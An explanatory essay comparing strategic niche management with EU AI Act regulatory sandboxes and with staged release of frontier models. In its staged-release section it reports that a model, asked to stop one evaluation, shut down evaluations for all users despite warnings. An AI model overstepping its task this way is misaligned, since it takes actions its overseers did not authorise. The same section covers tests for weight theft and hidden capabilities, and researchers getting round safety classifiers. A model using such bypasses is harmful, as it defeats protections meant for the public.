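# Strategic niche management and protected experimentation as a model for AI sandboxes

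## What strategic niche management is, and how it fared in transport and energy

Strategic niche management (SNM) is an approach to technology policy in which governments, firms or citizens' groups temporarily protect a promising technology while they try it in real use. Researchers in the Netherlands developed it in the 1990s, mostly with cleaner transport in mind. It belongs to transition studies, which examines how large systems such as transport or electricity supply change over decades. Regulators and AI companies now run protected trials of their own and face some of the same questions about what protection is for and when it should end. But SNM depends on failures being tolerable, which its founders could mostly take for granted when testing electric cars or bicycle pools.

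### Why new technologies fail before they improve

In *Regime shifts to sustainability through processes of niche formation* (1998), Kemp, Schot and Hoogma pointed out that ideas for cleaner technologies existed, but products that also met users' demands on performance and price were mostly not on the market. Part of the reason is that new technologies start out crude. In *Strategic niche management and sustainable innovation journeys* (2008), Schot and Geels borrow the historian Joel Mokyr's phrase "hopeful monstrosities" for inventions that have devoted backers but work badly. These inventions improve mainly through use, but few people will buy them while the established product is cheaper and does the job. They can therefore be abandoned before anyone learns how good they might have become.

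The established product is also supported by a regime, which consists of the technologies, rules, skills, infrastructures and habits that favour small improvements over radical change. For the petrol car, the regime includes filling stations, mechanics, engine factories, safety law and drivers' expectations of what a car should do. A selection pressure is anything that helps determine whether a technology survives, such as price, regulation, user preference or infrastructure. The term comes from evolutionary economics, which treats technical change as variation and selection.

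These pressures can block even modest inventions. *Experimenting for Sustainable Transport* (Hoogma, Kemp and colleagues, 2002) describes a device on some Volkswagen models that switched the engine off when the car stood still and cut city fuel consumption by 20 to 30 per cent. Volkswagen and its dealers did not dare to promote it because they expected drivers to worry that the engine would not start again. In Japan, strict safety rules for natural gas raised the price of on-board cylinders and refuelling stations to five times the level elsewhere, until the government changed the law in the mid-1990s. Hoogma and colleagues doubt that policy can remove such barriers one at a time, because they reinforce one another.

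A niche is a limited field of use in which a new technology faces different selection criteria from those of the mainstream market. Kemp, Mulder and Reschke, in *Evolutionary Theorising on Technological Change and Sustainable Development* (1999), distinguish market niches from technological ones. A product in a market niche covers its costs because users there value what it does well. Radial tyres, for example, began on high-performance sports cars. In a technological niche, the product is not yet profitable, so somebody has to cover the loss through subsidy, preferential treatment or free labour. SNM deals mainly with technological niches, in the hope of turning them into market niches and eventually into a new regime.

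### The definition and the five steps

Kemp, Schot and Hoogma defined strategic niche management (SNM) as "the creation, development and controlled phase-out of protected spaces" in which people develop and use promising technologies by experiment. They gave SNM two aims, learning whether the technology is desirable and speeding up its development and use. *Strategic Niche Management as a Tool for Transition to a Sustainable Transportation* (Schot, Kemp and colleagues, 1999) repeats these aims almost unchanged.

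The two aims are in tension. Anyone trying to find out whether a technology is desirable must be ready to conclude that it isn't, but wanting to spread it means having already half decided that it is. Hoogma and colleagues acknowledge that wider use requires people to settle on certain designs and habits, while learning requires them to keep the choice open. They think this conflict is unavoidable and perhaps even healthy.

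The method has five steps, the first of which is choosing a technology. Good candidates lie outside the existing regime, have much room for improvement and bring social benefits that the market undervalues. Kemp, Mulder and Reschke favour "pathway technologies", which are useful in the old system and open a way to a new one. Their example is energy storage, which helps a conventional grid meet peak demand and also makes wind and solar power easier to use. They advise backing several options at once, because nobody can tell beforehand which will turn out best.

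The next step is to choose where to run the experiment and with which users. The technology's advantages should matter a lot in that setting and its drawbacks little, as with electric vehicles in the fleets of a polluted city or renewable power in a remote area. There should also be something to learn there about the market, the design or the policy.

Setting up the experiment means deciding who takes part, what protection they get and what they will monitor. Companies can provide the protection as well as the state. The makers of the Smart car, for example, subsidised it themselves in the hope that it would later make a profit. The protection should be temporary and not too strong, or it will produce technologies that depend on it, which Hoogma and colleagues call "Mama's boys".

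Scaling up turns a single experiment into a niche. Organisers can link it with similar trials, enlarge it, bring in competitors or press for changes in regulation. Schot and colleagues observe that an experiment needs somebody in charge, while a niche is organised more loosely, through connecting projects and arguing over policy. They add that national or European recognition may help more than a lot of money.

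The last step, withdrawing the protection, has the least guidance. Schot and Geels write that the technology never gets started without protection, but that too much of it for too long produces white elephants. They also accept that SNM research should have paid more attention to how protection can be phased out. This is a serious gap, because the definition of SNM includes a controlled phase-out.

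### What should happen inside the niche

Early SNM researchers thought that a niche succeeds or fails through three internal processes. The first is the development of expectations, which should become more specific, more widely shared and supported by project results. The second is the building of networks, which should be broad enough to include outsiders and deep enough that participants can commit their own organisations. The third is learning, which covers engineering as well as user preferences, maintenance, production, regulation, cultural meaning and side effects.

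SNM researchers distinguish two orders of learning. First-order learning is about how to improve a design, such as how to get another twenty kilometres out of a battery. Second-order learning is about whether the assumptions behind the design are right, for example whether a household needs a car with the range of a petrol car, or needs its own car at all. They value second-order learning highly because a trial that only improves the design doesn't change the idea of a car that prevails in the regime.

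Protection went largely unexamined until Smith and Raven's *What is protective space?* (2012) divided it into three functions. Shielding holds off selection pressures, as when a grant covers the extra cost of an electric van. Nurturing supports development, chiefly through the expectations, networks and learning just described. Empowering helps the technology compete with the regime or change it. On the "fit-and-conform" route, the technology improves until it can win under existing rules. On the "stretch-and-transform" route, its advocates get the rules changed, for example through a tax on carbon or a ban on petrol engines in city centres. The second route is politically much harder, because firms with money and connections have a stake in the old rules.

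This complicates the final step. A technology that survives without its subsidy may have improved, or its supporters may have become more powerful, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which.

### Car sharing, battery cars and wind turbines

Swiss car sharing is the clearest success in the early literature. According to Kemp, Mulder and Reschke, it began in 1987 with two co-operatives that had about a dozen people between them. Mobility Carsharing Switzerland, which grew out of these co-operatives, had 22,000 members by 1998. The technology was ordinary, but the way people owned and booked it was new. The members were already committed to the idea and protected it themselves by lending money at little or no interest, doing the billing, cleaning and repairs, putting up with small inconveniences, and helping to obtain favours such as cheaper parking from local authorities.

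As car sharing grew, it took on paid staff and electronic systems for access, reservations and accounts. The better service attracted customers who would not have done chores such as washing the cars, and the protection that the early volunteers had provided mattered less. Kemp, Mulder and Reschke think it very unlikely that a commercial provider could have built such a service from scratch, because a dense network of cars would have cost too much up front and paying customers would have demanded good service from the first day. Still, 22,000 people were about 0.3 per cent of the Swiss population, so car sharing had become a healthy niche but had left the car regime intact.

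The battery car fared worse. By the late 1990s it had captured one niche, the milk cart, but could not move from there into the car market. Milk rounds are short and slow, with many stops, whereas car buyers wanted range and speed. A typical electric car of the time went about 100 kilometres on a charge, reached 90 kilometres an hour and took about six hours to recharge. Large research programmes failed to close the gap, and decades of use in milk carts did little to produce an electric car that a family would buy. A niche can thus be too unlike the mainstream market to prepare a technology for it.

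The situation in 1999 did not last. Lithium-ion batteries, which had matured in camcorders, phones and laptops, closed much of the gap, while subsidies and emission rules, above all in China, created demand. By the mid-2020s roughly one in five new cars sold worldwide was a battery car or a plug-in hybrid. Kemp, Mulder and Reschke had suggested that hybrids might build up a market for car batteries, but much of the batteries' development took place in consumer electronics, which no transport experiment would have included.

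Denmark and California developed wind power differently. Danish manufacturers began with small, robust turbines and gradually scaled them up, while Californian developers chose large machines designed from aerodynamic theory. The Danish approach prevailed. Kemp, Mulder and Reschke attribute the split to different institutions and early design choices. Small turbines may also have cost little to replace when they broke, which would have let manufacturers improve each generation by learning from the last one's breakdowns, though this goes further than their account. If so, this case shows SNM at its best, and it depended on failures being small, frequent and easy to inspect.

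### The European transport project

Between 1996 and 1999 the European Commission funded a broader study. Schot co-ordinated teams from the Netherlands, Sweden, Germany, Switzerland and Britain, together with the Commission's own research centre in Seville. They were to study 12 initiatives already under way in Europe, though the later book refers to sixteen case studies. The cases included 60 converted electric vehicles on the German island of Rügen, a plan to put 350 electric vehicles on the road in Mendrisio in Switzerland, a smart-card bicycle pool in Portsmouth and on-demand minibuses in London. The researchers examined these trials, which others had set up and run, and then wrote a workbook for people planning new ones.

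Schot and colleagues sorted the experiments by whether the organisers looked only at a product or at the whole system around it, and by whether they assumed that users would keep their habits or allowed for new ones.

| Focus | Users | What the experiment mainly does | Most likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Keep their habits | Tests new components and whether users accept them | Stays a technological niche |
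| Product | May form new habits | Develops a greener product for a new group of buyers | Becomes a market niche |
| System | Keep their habits | Makes the existing system work better | Becomes part of the existing regime |
| System | May form new habits | Lets products, systems and habits change together | Becomes an element of a new regime |

The last column is the most interesting but the least well supported. Schot and colleagues acknowledge that any kind of experiment can lead to any of the results. The table has only about a dozen cases spread over four boxes, so it is better read as a hypothesis about design than as a finding about outcomes.

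The experiments had almost no direct benefits. None had a substantial effect on employment, though they gave work, often part-time, to managers, publicity staff, monitors and mechanics, and visiting study groups brought some trade to local hotels. The environmental effects were generally negligible because the trials were so small, which also limited any harm. As for the larger purpose, the team judged the link between experiments and regimes to be indirect and uncertain, and held that no theory could identify in advance which experiments would transform a regime. They described SNM as a way to "probe and learn" that could not push a technology through.

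### Over-optimism, and a longer view

Three years later the founders, Hoogma and colleagues, admitted more bluntly that they had been "certainly over-optimistic about the potential of SNM as a tool for transition", in a passage that Schot and Geels reprint at length. They concluded that "experiments influence the world but do not bring particular futures about". They had expected success in a niche to reinforce itself until the technology spread beyond it, but this feedback was far weaker and slower than expected, taking five years or more. The trials stayed isolated, and the firms and agencies involved did not change their strategies or invest heavily afterwards.

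Poor design explains some of this. Hoogma and colleagues complained that the experiments were not set up to challenge basic assumptions about how people travel. Schot and Geels reviewed ten years of research on energy, farming and sanitation as well as transport, and repeatedly found that organisers had invited too narrow a circle of participants. Organisers also treated users as consumers with fixed needs, surveying them for their reaction to a finished product. Failed niches tended to have either too few outsiders to question the assumptions or too few people from the established industry to provide money and a route to wider use.

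This evidence gives SNM only limited support. As of 2008, researchers had used SNM almost entirely to interpret past projects, and nobody had used it to guide one in progress. Schot and Geels report a correlation between the design of experiments and their outcomes, but it comes from case studies by researchers who already knew the outcomes. They also argue, fairly, that the troubles of these projects do not refute SNM, since the organisers were not following it, but by the same reasoning Swiss car sharing does not confirm it.

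In 2007 the technology scholars Hommels, Peters and Bijker made a more basic objection. They argued that SNM gives too much protection, and that innovations do better when they face risk and opposition from the start. Schot and Geels answer that SNM was always meant to include controlled exposure to selection pressure, and that these technologies would never have got started without some shelter, because neither customers nor manufacturers were asking for them. This answer is sound, but it doesn't settle how much exposure innovations should have, or when, which is again the problem of the last step.

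After 2002, SNM researchers began to follow niches over longer periods, treating each project as one step in a sequence. On this view, a failed project can still help if somebody carries its lessons to the next one. In Dutch solar power in the late 1990s, Shell, which took part in most of the projects, often did this. Competition discourages sharing lessons, because firms that hope to sell the product have reason to keep their results to themselves.

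They also studied more closely how niches and regimes affect each other. On the newer view, a niche rarely overturns a regime by its own growth. It needs an opening, which usually comes from outside, such as an oil shock, a new law or a slow change in public values. Sometimes the technology enters the regime without resistance, as biomass did in the Netherlands when power companies burned it alongside coal, and changes the regime from within.

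The gas turbine, whose history Kemp, Mulder and Reschke trace, shows how long a technology can take to reach wide use. An inventor patented the first one in 1791. The first working machines, at the start of the twentieth century, had a thermal efficiency of around 3 per cent, and engineers gave up for a time on using them to generate electricity. Development continued in blast furnaces, aircraft superchargers and later jet engines. After the Second World War the turbine returned to power stations, at first to cover peaks in demand. By the early 1970s it outperformed steam turbines, but it was not widely used until oil prices rose and public pressure grew against pollution and nuclear power. Designs from 1980 to 1995 reached efficiencies of 45 to 55 per cent.

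### Three kinds of protected AI testing

"Sandboxes" and protected testing for AI can mean at least three things, and the differences matter for any comparison with SNM. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a firm tests an innovation under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relief from certain rules; the EU's AI Act provides for such schemes. Any relief shields the firm from a selection pressure, much as a niche does. A test environment is an isolated computing environment in which developers run an AI system so that its actions do not reach outside systems. Unlike a niche, it protects the outside world from the experiment, by containing the harm if the experiment fails. In staged deployment, a developer releases an AI model to successively larger groups or with successively fewer restrictions, with a decision at each step. Real users are already using the model by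 then, and the developer controls only how many of them there are and how much the model will do for them.

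## AI regulatory sandboxes compared with protected niches

A regulatory sandbox looks much like an SNM experiment, but the two ideas developed separately. SNM's founders worried that good technologies were failing for lack of a market, whereas regulators built the first sandboxes for firms that had a product to sell but could not tell whether the rules allowed it.

### From financial regulation to the AI Act

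The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, opened the first scheme called a regulatory sandbox in 2016. British firms normally need authorisation before they can offer customers a financial product. In the sandbox, the FCA could grant an authorisation that covered only the test, waive some of its own rules, or promise not to take enforcement action. It received 146 applications in the first two rounds and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). One forerunner of the sandbox dates from 2004, when the central bank of the Philippines let two telephone companies run mobile-money services for which it had no rules. It monitored them closely and issued formal guidelines five years later.

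Regulators in energy, transport, telecommunications and health set up their own schemes, some without the exemptions. The French data protection authority calls its scheme a "sandbox" but not a "regulatory" one, because EU law does not let it waive any legal requirement. The word now covers anything from a temporary waiver to a series of meetings with an official. The European Parliament had been calling for sandboxes since 2019, according to Marcelin (2026) in *AI regulatory sandboxes*. The European Commission included them in its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, and the final Act of 2024 obliges every member state to set one up or join one.

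The EU has since turned to sandboxes in general. On 4 December 2026, member states agreed a recommendation on common principles, according to a statement by the Council of the EU (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). It invites governments to set clear conditions on eligibility, liability and confidentiality, to plan how a product will reach the market after the test, and to have procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm. It also allows temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The recommendation is not binding, and the Commission's proposal was aimed at fields that EU sandbox legislation does not yet cover, so the AI Act's rules stay as they are. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, nevertheless reads the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom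 up. If that is right, sandboxes may become a way to change rules as well as explain them, which would bring them closer to SNM.

The Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, and Bauknecht and Kubeczko (2024) have linked SNM to regulatory experiments in energy. Writing on AI sandboxes draws mainly on financial regulation, data protection and product-safety law, and seldom if ever mentions SNM, so the comparison below is mostly a reconstruction.

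### What the AI Act provides

The main rules are in Article 57 of the Act, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* gives the current wording. These rules apply to "providers", meaning companies that develop an AI system and put it on the market, or intend to. Article 58 adds the conditions of entry, but the European Commission's *Article 58* page gives the text from before this year's amendments. Under that version, any provider that meets the published criteria may take part, alone or with a customer who will use the system. The authority has three months to answer an application, and small firms and start-ups pay nothing except in unusual cases.

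The firm and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out what they will test, how, for how long and with what safeguards. During the test, the authority supervises the firm, advises it on what the law requires and helps it look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the system uses personal data, the data protection authority also takes part. If a significant risk appears, the firm must reduce it. If it can't, the authority may suspend or end the test.

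A firm that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaking the AI Act. It is also protected from fines under other laws if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the test and gave guidance. The firm remains liable for any damage it does to third parties. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the firm's activities and their results, and on request supplies written proof of the activities completed successfully. Other authorities must take these documents "positively into account" when they check the system against the Act, but neither amounts to approval.

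Some sandbox testing may involve real people and real decisions. The Act also allows such tests outside a sandbox, under the conditions in Article 60 (activemind.legal, *Article 60*).

| | Inside a sandbox | Outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Firm and authority agree a plan | Authority approves the firm's plan; 30 days of silence counts as approval unless national law rules this out |
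| Length | Whatever suits the project; the authority can extend it | Up to six months, with a possible extension of six more |
| People affected | Firm and authority agree the safeguards | Informed consent, with an exception for law enforcement |
| Fines | None if the firm follows the plan and guidance in good faith | No special relief |
| Damage | The firm is liable | The firm is liable |
| At the end | Exit report and, on request, written proof | Firm notifies the authority of the outcome |

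Outside a sandbox, people must also be able to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides. This may be the most important condition on the list, since it limits testing to cases where a mistake can be undone. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, brought the two routes closer by requiring sandbox plans to include any real-world testing plan. It also extended testing outside sandboxes to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

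The Omnibus also gave governments more time, moving the deadline for each member state to have a sandbox running from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Few countries looked likely to meet the original deadline. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, in which only Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were building one, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. More sandboxes may have opened since. Spain's began in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI whose uses could seriously affect people's safety or rights.

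### A hiring tool in the sandbox

The Act would class a start-up's tool for reading job applications and ranking candidates as high-risk. The firm would have to manage risks, document the system and ensure that a person oversees it. For AI used in employment, these duties apply from 2 December 2027. If the firm's country opened its sandbox on the last permitted day and the authority took its full three months to accept the firm, the firm would have only about a month to test the tool there before the duties applied.

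In SNM, someone first chooses a technology because it promises a benefit that the market undervalues. In an AI sandbox, the start-up puts itself forward by applying. The authority checks whether the tool is eligible and what legal questions it raises, but does not have to decide whether society would be better off if software ranked job applicants.

The next step in SNM is to choose a setting that suits the technology. The start-up might propose a supermarket chain that receives thousands of applications for similar jobs and has trouble reading them all. That would also be a sensible starting point under SNM, but the sandbox plan is more likely to start from the legal question, such as how much a recruiter must be able to see and change for the oversight to count.

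The two methods are most alike in their set-up. The firm might first run the tool on old applications and compare its rankings with the recruiters' choices. It could then try the tool on live vacancies at a few shops, with the applicants' consent and a recruiter who reads every application whatever its rank. The plan would state what the firm will measure, such as whether men and women with similar experience get similar scores.

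Suppose testing shows that the tool marks down people who have taken several years out of work, most of whom are women. The firm removes the length of career gaps from the data and tests again. This is first-order learning, and a sandbox is well suited to it because the authority can demand a remedy and stop the trial if none works. Second-order learning would mean asking whether past hiring decisions are a good guide to who will do the job well, or whether the recruiter needs a ranking at all. Nothing in the Act stops an official from raising such questions, but the firm came to find out how to sell its product lawfully, and both sides can finish the plan without addressing them.

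After that the firm leaves with its exit report and the sandbox's role ends, whereas in SNM the scaling up would start at this point. Under the Act, authorities and outside assessors are to use the report to speed up the checks that a system must pass before sale. But providers of hiring tools carry out that check themselves, so the report helps them less with approval than it might seem. It may still help if an authority investigates the tool later.

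### What the sandbox protects a firm from

A regulatory sandbox shields a firm from legal uncertainty. It offers no subsidy or guaranteed customers, and the firm still bears the ordinary risk of losing money. The electric cars in strategic niche management's experiments needed protection from competition, but an AI hiring tool does not, because companies already buy such software.

Even this protection is limited, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the fines for breaching them, mostly apply once a system is on the market or in service, while the sandbox deals with systems before that stage. The firm is therefore spared fines that it would seldom have faced during the test. The relief may be more useful under other laws, such as data protection law, although lawyers doubt whether the AI Act can stop another authority from imposing fines under its own law. The FCA could offer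 more, because its firms could not have traded at all without permission. In Smith and Raven's terms, an AI sandbox provides little shielding and some nurturing, mostly through advice.

The Act does not require anyone to ask whether the public wants the technology, though one of its recitals, which Prighter reproduces alongside the articles, suggests that authorities could involve civil society organisations. Applicants in the supermarket test would have a narrower say, because the plan in this example asks for their consent. The Act leaves such safeguards inside a sandbox to the firm and the authority, who could borrow from its consent rules for tests outside sandboxes. Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024) lists what those rules require a firm to explain, including the purpose and length of the test, how to ask for a decision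 to be reversed, and people's right to refuse or withdraw without being disadvantaged. Applicants who agree to the test are not necessarily endorsing automated hiring. SNM's record on asking what the public wants is not much better, but its researchers at least count that as a failure.

A single trial could still have a wider effect if others learned from it. National authorities must publish annual reports, or summaries of them, covering incidents, lessons and suggestions for changing the rules. The exit reports contain the detail, but even the Commission needs the firm's agreement to see one, and publication requires the consent of both the firm and the authority. Lessons can still spread through public guidance. In December 2025, Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, drew on its experience with the first systems to publish compliance guidelines that any firm can read. Such publications build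 up knowledge about applying the law. A niche also builds up customers, suppliers, repairers and political supporters, but the Act does not make anyone responsible for bringing these together for hiring tools, or give anyone an evident reason to do so.

Sandboxes handle the end of protection better than SNM, whose researchers never worked out how to end it. A sandbox plan has a time limit, and when it runs out the ordinary law applies in full. Because the help is mainly advice, a firm is unlikely to grow dependent on it. But the end date may have little to do with what anyone has learned. An authority can extend the test, but a firm can also leave on schedule with its hardest question unanswered, and the authority then has only its normal powers over the product.

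### Evidence from finance and energy

The best-known evidence comes from the FCA's sandbox. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, compared financial technology firms that entered with firms that did not. Those that entered raised about 15 per cent more capital afterwards, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 per cent. Better firms may be more likely to get in, and the FCA chose entrants partly for being innovative and ready to test. But the results held up when the researchers compared early entrants with firms that entered in later rounds, which had passed the same selection, and with similar firms that never took part.

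This evidence is much stronger than any SNM has produced, but it concerns only investment. Investors may have put more into these firms because the sandbox improved the products, because it settled legal doubts, or because they took admission as a mark of quality. The study's explanation is that investors knew more about the firms and that regulation became less costly or uncertain. The evidence does not show that customers were safer or better served. It is also unclear how far the result applies to AI, where most firms need no licence and the authority has less to offer them.

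The Dutch experience with energy is less encouraging. From 2015 to 2018, energy co-operatives and homeowners' associations in the Netherlands could apply for exemptions from electricity law that let them supply power to one another and set their own network charges. *Participatory Experimentation with Energy Law* (van der Waal, Das and van der Schoor, 2020) studied four approved projects through interviews and documents, and concluded that such groups needed stronger incentives, funding, expert help and better co-operation from others in the sector, including local grid operators. The government reportedly dropped plans for a broader successor scheme after legal objections from the Council of State, which advises it on legislation.

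There were only four projects, and volunteers running a neighbourhood grid have little in common with a software start-up. Even so, the case fits what Hoogma and colleagues said about barriers that reinforce one another. The exemption removed only the legal barrier, and the groups still faced the others. The case also shows that protection can end for reasons unrelated to whether the technology is ready.

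### Objections to AI sandboxes

Firms may not want to join. In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), Ahern lists attractiveness to providers among the main challenges, along with capacity and co-ordination. Taking part takes staff time and requires firms to show an unfinished product to officials who may later have to enforce the law against them. Marcelin cites the World Bank's work on financial sandboxes, which warns that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. Advocates answer that small firms get free advice they would otherwise have to buy from lawyers, and that less legal doubt makes it easier to raise money. The British study supports the second point. These benefits matter most to inexperienced firms with a difficult legal question, and a large company with its own legal department has less reason to apply.

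National sandboxes may also differ in quality. Marcelin notes that some authorities could end up with more resources than others, and that providers might choose the less stringent ones. Under Article 58, taking part in one country's sandbox has the same legal effect across the EU, which is convenient for firms but gives them more reason to choose a lenient sandbox. To address this, the Commission published draft common rules on entry, monitoring and exit in December 2025. The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, to open an EU-level sandbox. It would cover many of the products that companies build on their own general-purpose models, with priority for smaller firms. Common procedures should narrow the differences between national sandboxes, but understaffed authorities would still need people with specialist skills, such as testing a hiring tool for bias.

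The most serious objection is that the harm from a failed test can fall on people who have no stake in the experiment. The early members of the Swiss car-sharing co-operatives put up with the inconvenience of a service they had set up for themselves, but job applicants have no such stake in the hiring tool. They can refuse to take part, but those who need the job may doubt that they can refuse without consequences. An applicant whom the tool wrongly ranks low may never find out. Those who do would have to prove the damage to get compensation, and the company that owes it may be a start-up with little money.

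Defenders of sandboxes can point to the safeguards and argue that the alternative is worse. Without a sandbox, the same firm could check its own hiring tool, declare that it complied and sell it to hundreds of employers before any official had looked at it. A supervised test at a few shops exposes fewer people and gives somebody the power to stop it. This is a good argument while the vacancy is still open, because a recruiter can go back to the rejected applications, but it is weaker once someone else has the job.

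## Staged release of frontier models compared with protected niches

Regulatory sandboxes mostly suit products with a single purpose, such as the hiring tool. Developers usually release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to the public in stages. Supporters of staged deployment and of SNM both expect real use to teach them things that laboratory tests can't, but they differ in what they are trying to protect.

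### The steps and who controls them

A developer usually lets its own staff use a frontier model first, then outside testers, then a limited group of customers, and finally anyone who signs up. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that others can run it on their own computers. The steps often overlap, and many releases skip some.

| Step | What the developer can learn | Who decides to go further | Can the developer reverse it? |
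|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the model behaves during long, ordinary work | The company | Yes, apart from damage already done |
| Selected testers | Whether experts can get dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards | The company, which usually picks the testers | Yes |
| Limited customers | How useful the model is and what new problems it causes | The company, sometimes with a government | Yes, by closing accounts |
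| General access | How the public misuses it, and how often safeguards block harmless requests | The company, unless a government intervenes | It can end access, but can't take back what people have learned or made |
| Downloadable weights | Mostly what outsiders choose to report | Nobody, as this is the last step | No |

Most frontier models run on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can monitor use, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. If the developer releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can copy them, retrain the model and remove its safeguards. The developer can publish a better version later but can't recall the old one.

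### GPT-2

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the largest version, citing the risk of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" (quoted in KDnuggets, *OpenAI's GPT-2*, 2019), and published successively larger versions over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the time between releases allowed OpenAI to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

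In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave text from the largest GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the gain from the last increase in size appeared small. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI released the full model in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

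It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, replicated GPT-2 in August, and OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI also published the weights at each stage, so it could not have withdrawn any version, but releasing the smaller ones first limited the harm that a single mistaken release could do.

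### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model and said it would not release it to the general public. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them. This skill can help defenders repair software or attackers break in, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's testing, gives this as the main reason for the restriction.

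Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Before that, a small team ran about a dozen sets of tests during a 24-hour hold on general internal use, the company's first for any model. The team checked, for example, whether the model would help to steal its own weights or hide what it could do. Outside testers, including some from governments, examined risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In one test the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed against a simulated industrial control system.

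The first customers took part in Project Glasswing, a programme that let them use the model only for cybersecurity. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, which resembles the subsidies in SNM experiments. Its choice of participants also fits SNM's advice to start with users for whom the technology's advantages matter most.

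Anthropic vetted the partners and ran automated monitoring for misuse, such as writing computer worms. It did not block suspicious requests, because legitimate security work often looks like an attack. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group of unauthorised users still gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

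Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May. Anthropic had also scanned open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws. They had fixed 75 of these, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. It wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, describing its new safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, but an outsider could not have guessed from the earlier statement that a release was so close.

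Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted users. Fable 5 used classifiers, separate AI systems that looked for dangerous requests and passed them to a weaker model. An outside bug-hunting programme found no universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks) in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

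On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws. Even so, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Anthropic again released one public and one restricted model in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

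### What developers learn from real use

Developers argue that gradual release reveals problems that laboratory tests miss, and experience with Mythos Preview supports this argument. The 24-hour review found no sign that the model was pursuing harmful goals of its own, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using it under monitoring. In one case, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions, and changed the model's training in response.

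Its explanation is that the worst behaviour was rare, automated tests could not closely imitate long sessions on networked computers, and a small test group could not supply enough variety. SNM rests on a similar argument. A household that drives an electric car every day learns things about charging, repairs and its own habits that engineers would not discover on a test track.

A limited release can also involve too few people to reveal much. Anthropic's small pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents of this kind, although the company's own staff had run into them during much heavier use. The staff incidents also happened on systems that Anthropic could inspect and repair, whereas a member of the public might not notice what had gone wrong.

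Participants in Project Glasswing also learned about their own assumptions. They had set out to find flaws faster, and discovered that there were now too few people to check and fix them. Anthropic responded by planning to shift its support towards repairs. This comes close to second-order learning, closer than most of the transport experiments came.

The programme did not, however, test whether it was wise to build such a model. Anthropic's case for going ahead rests partly on its expectation that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months. If so, the time available for the trial depended on rivals' progress, regardless of how much its participants still had to learn. OpenAI had faced the same difficulty with GPT-2.

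### The company as promoter, experimenter and judge

In a staged release, the company that hopes to sell the model also runs the trial and decides whether it went well. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the company's risk assessment. The policy behind that assessment is voluntary, and Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview although the policy did not require it.

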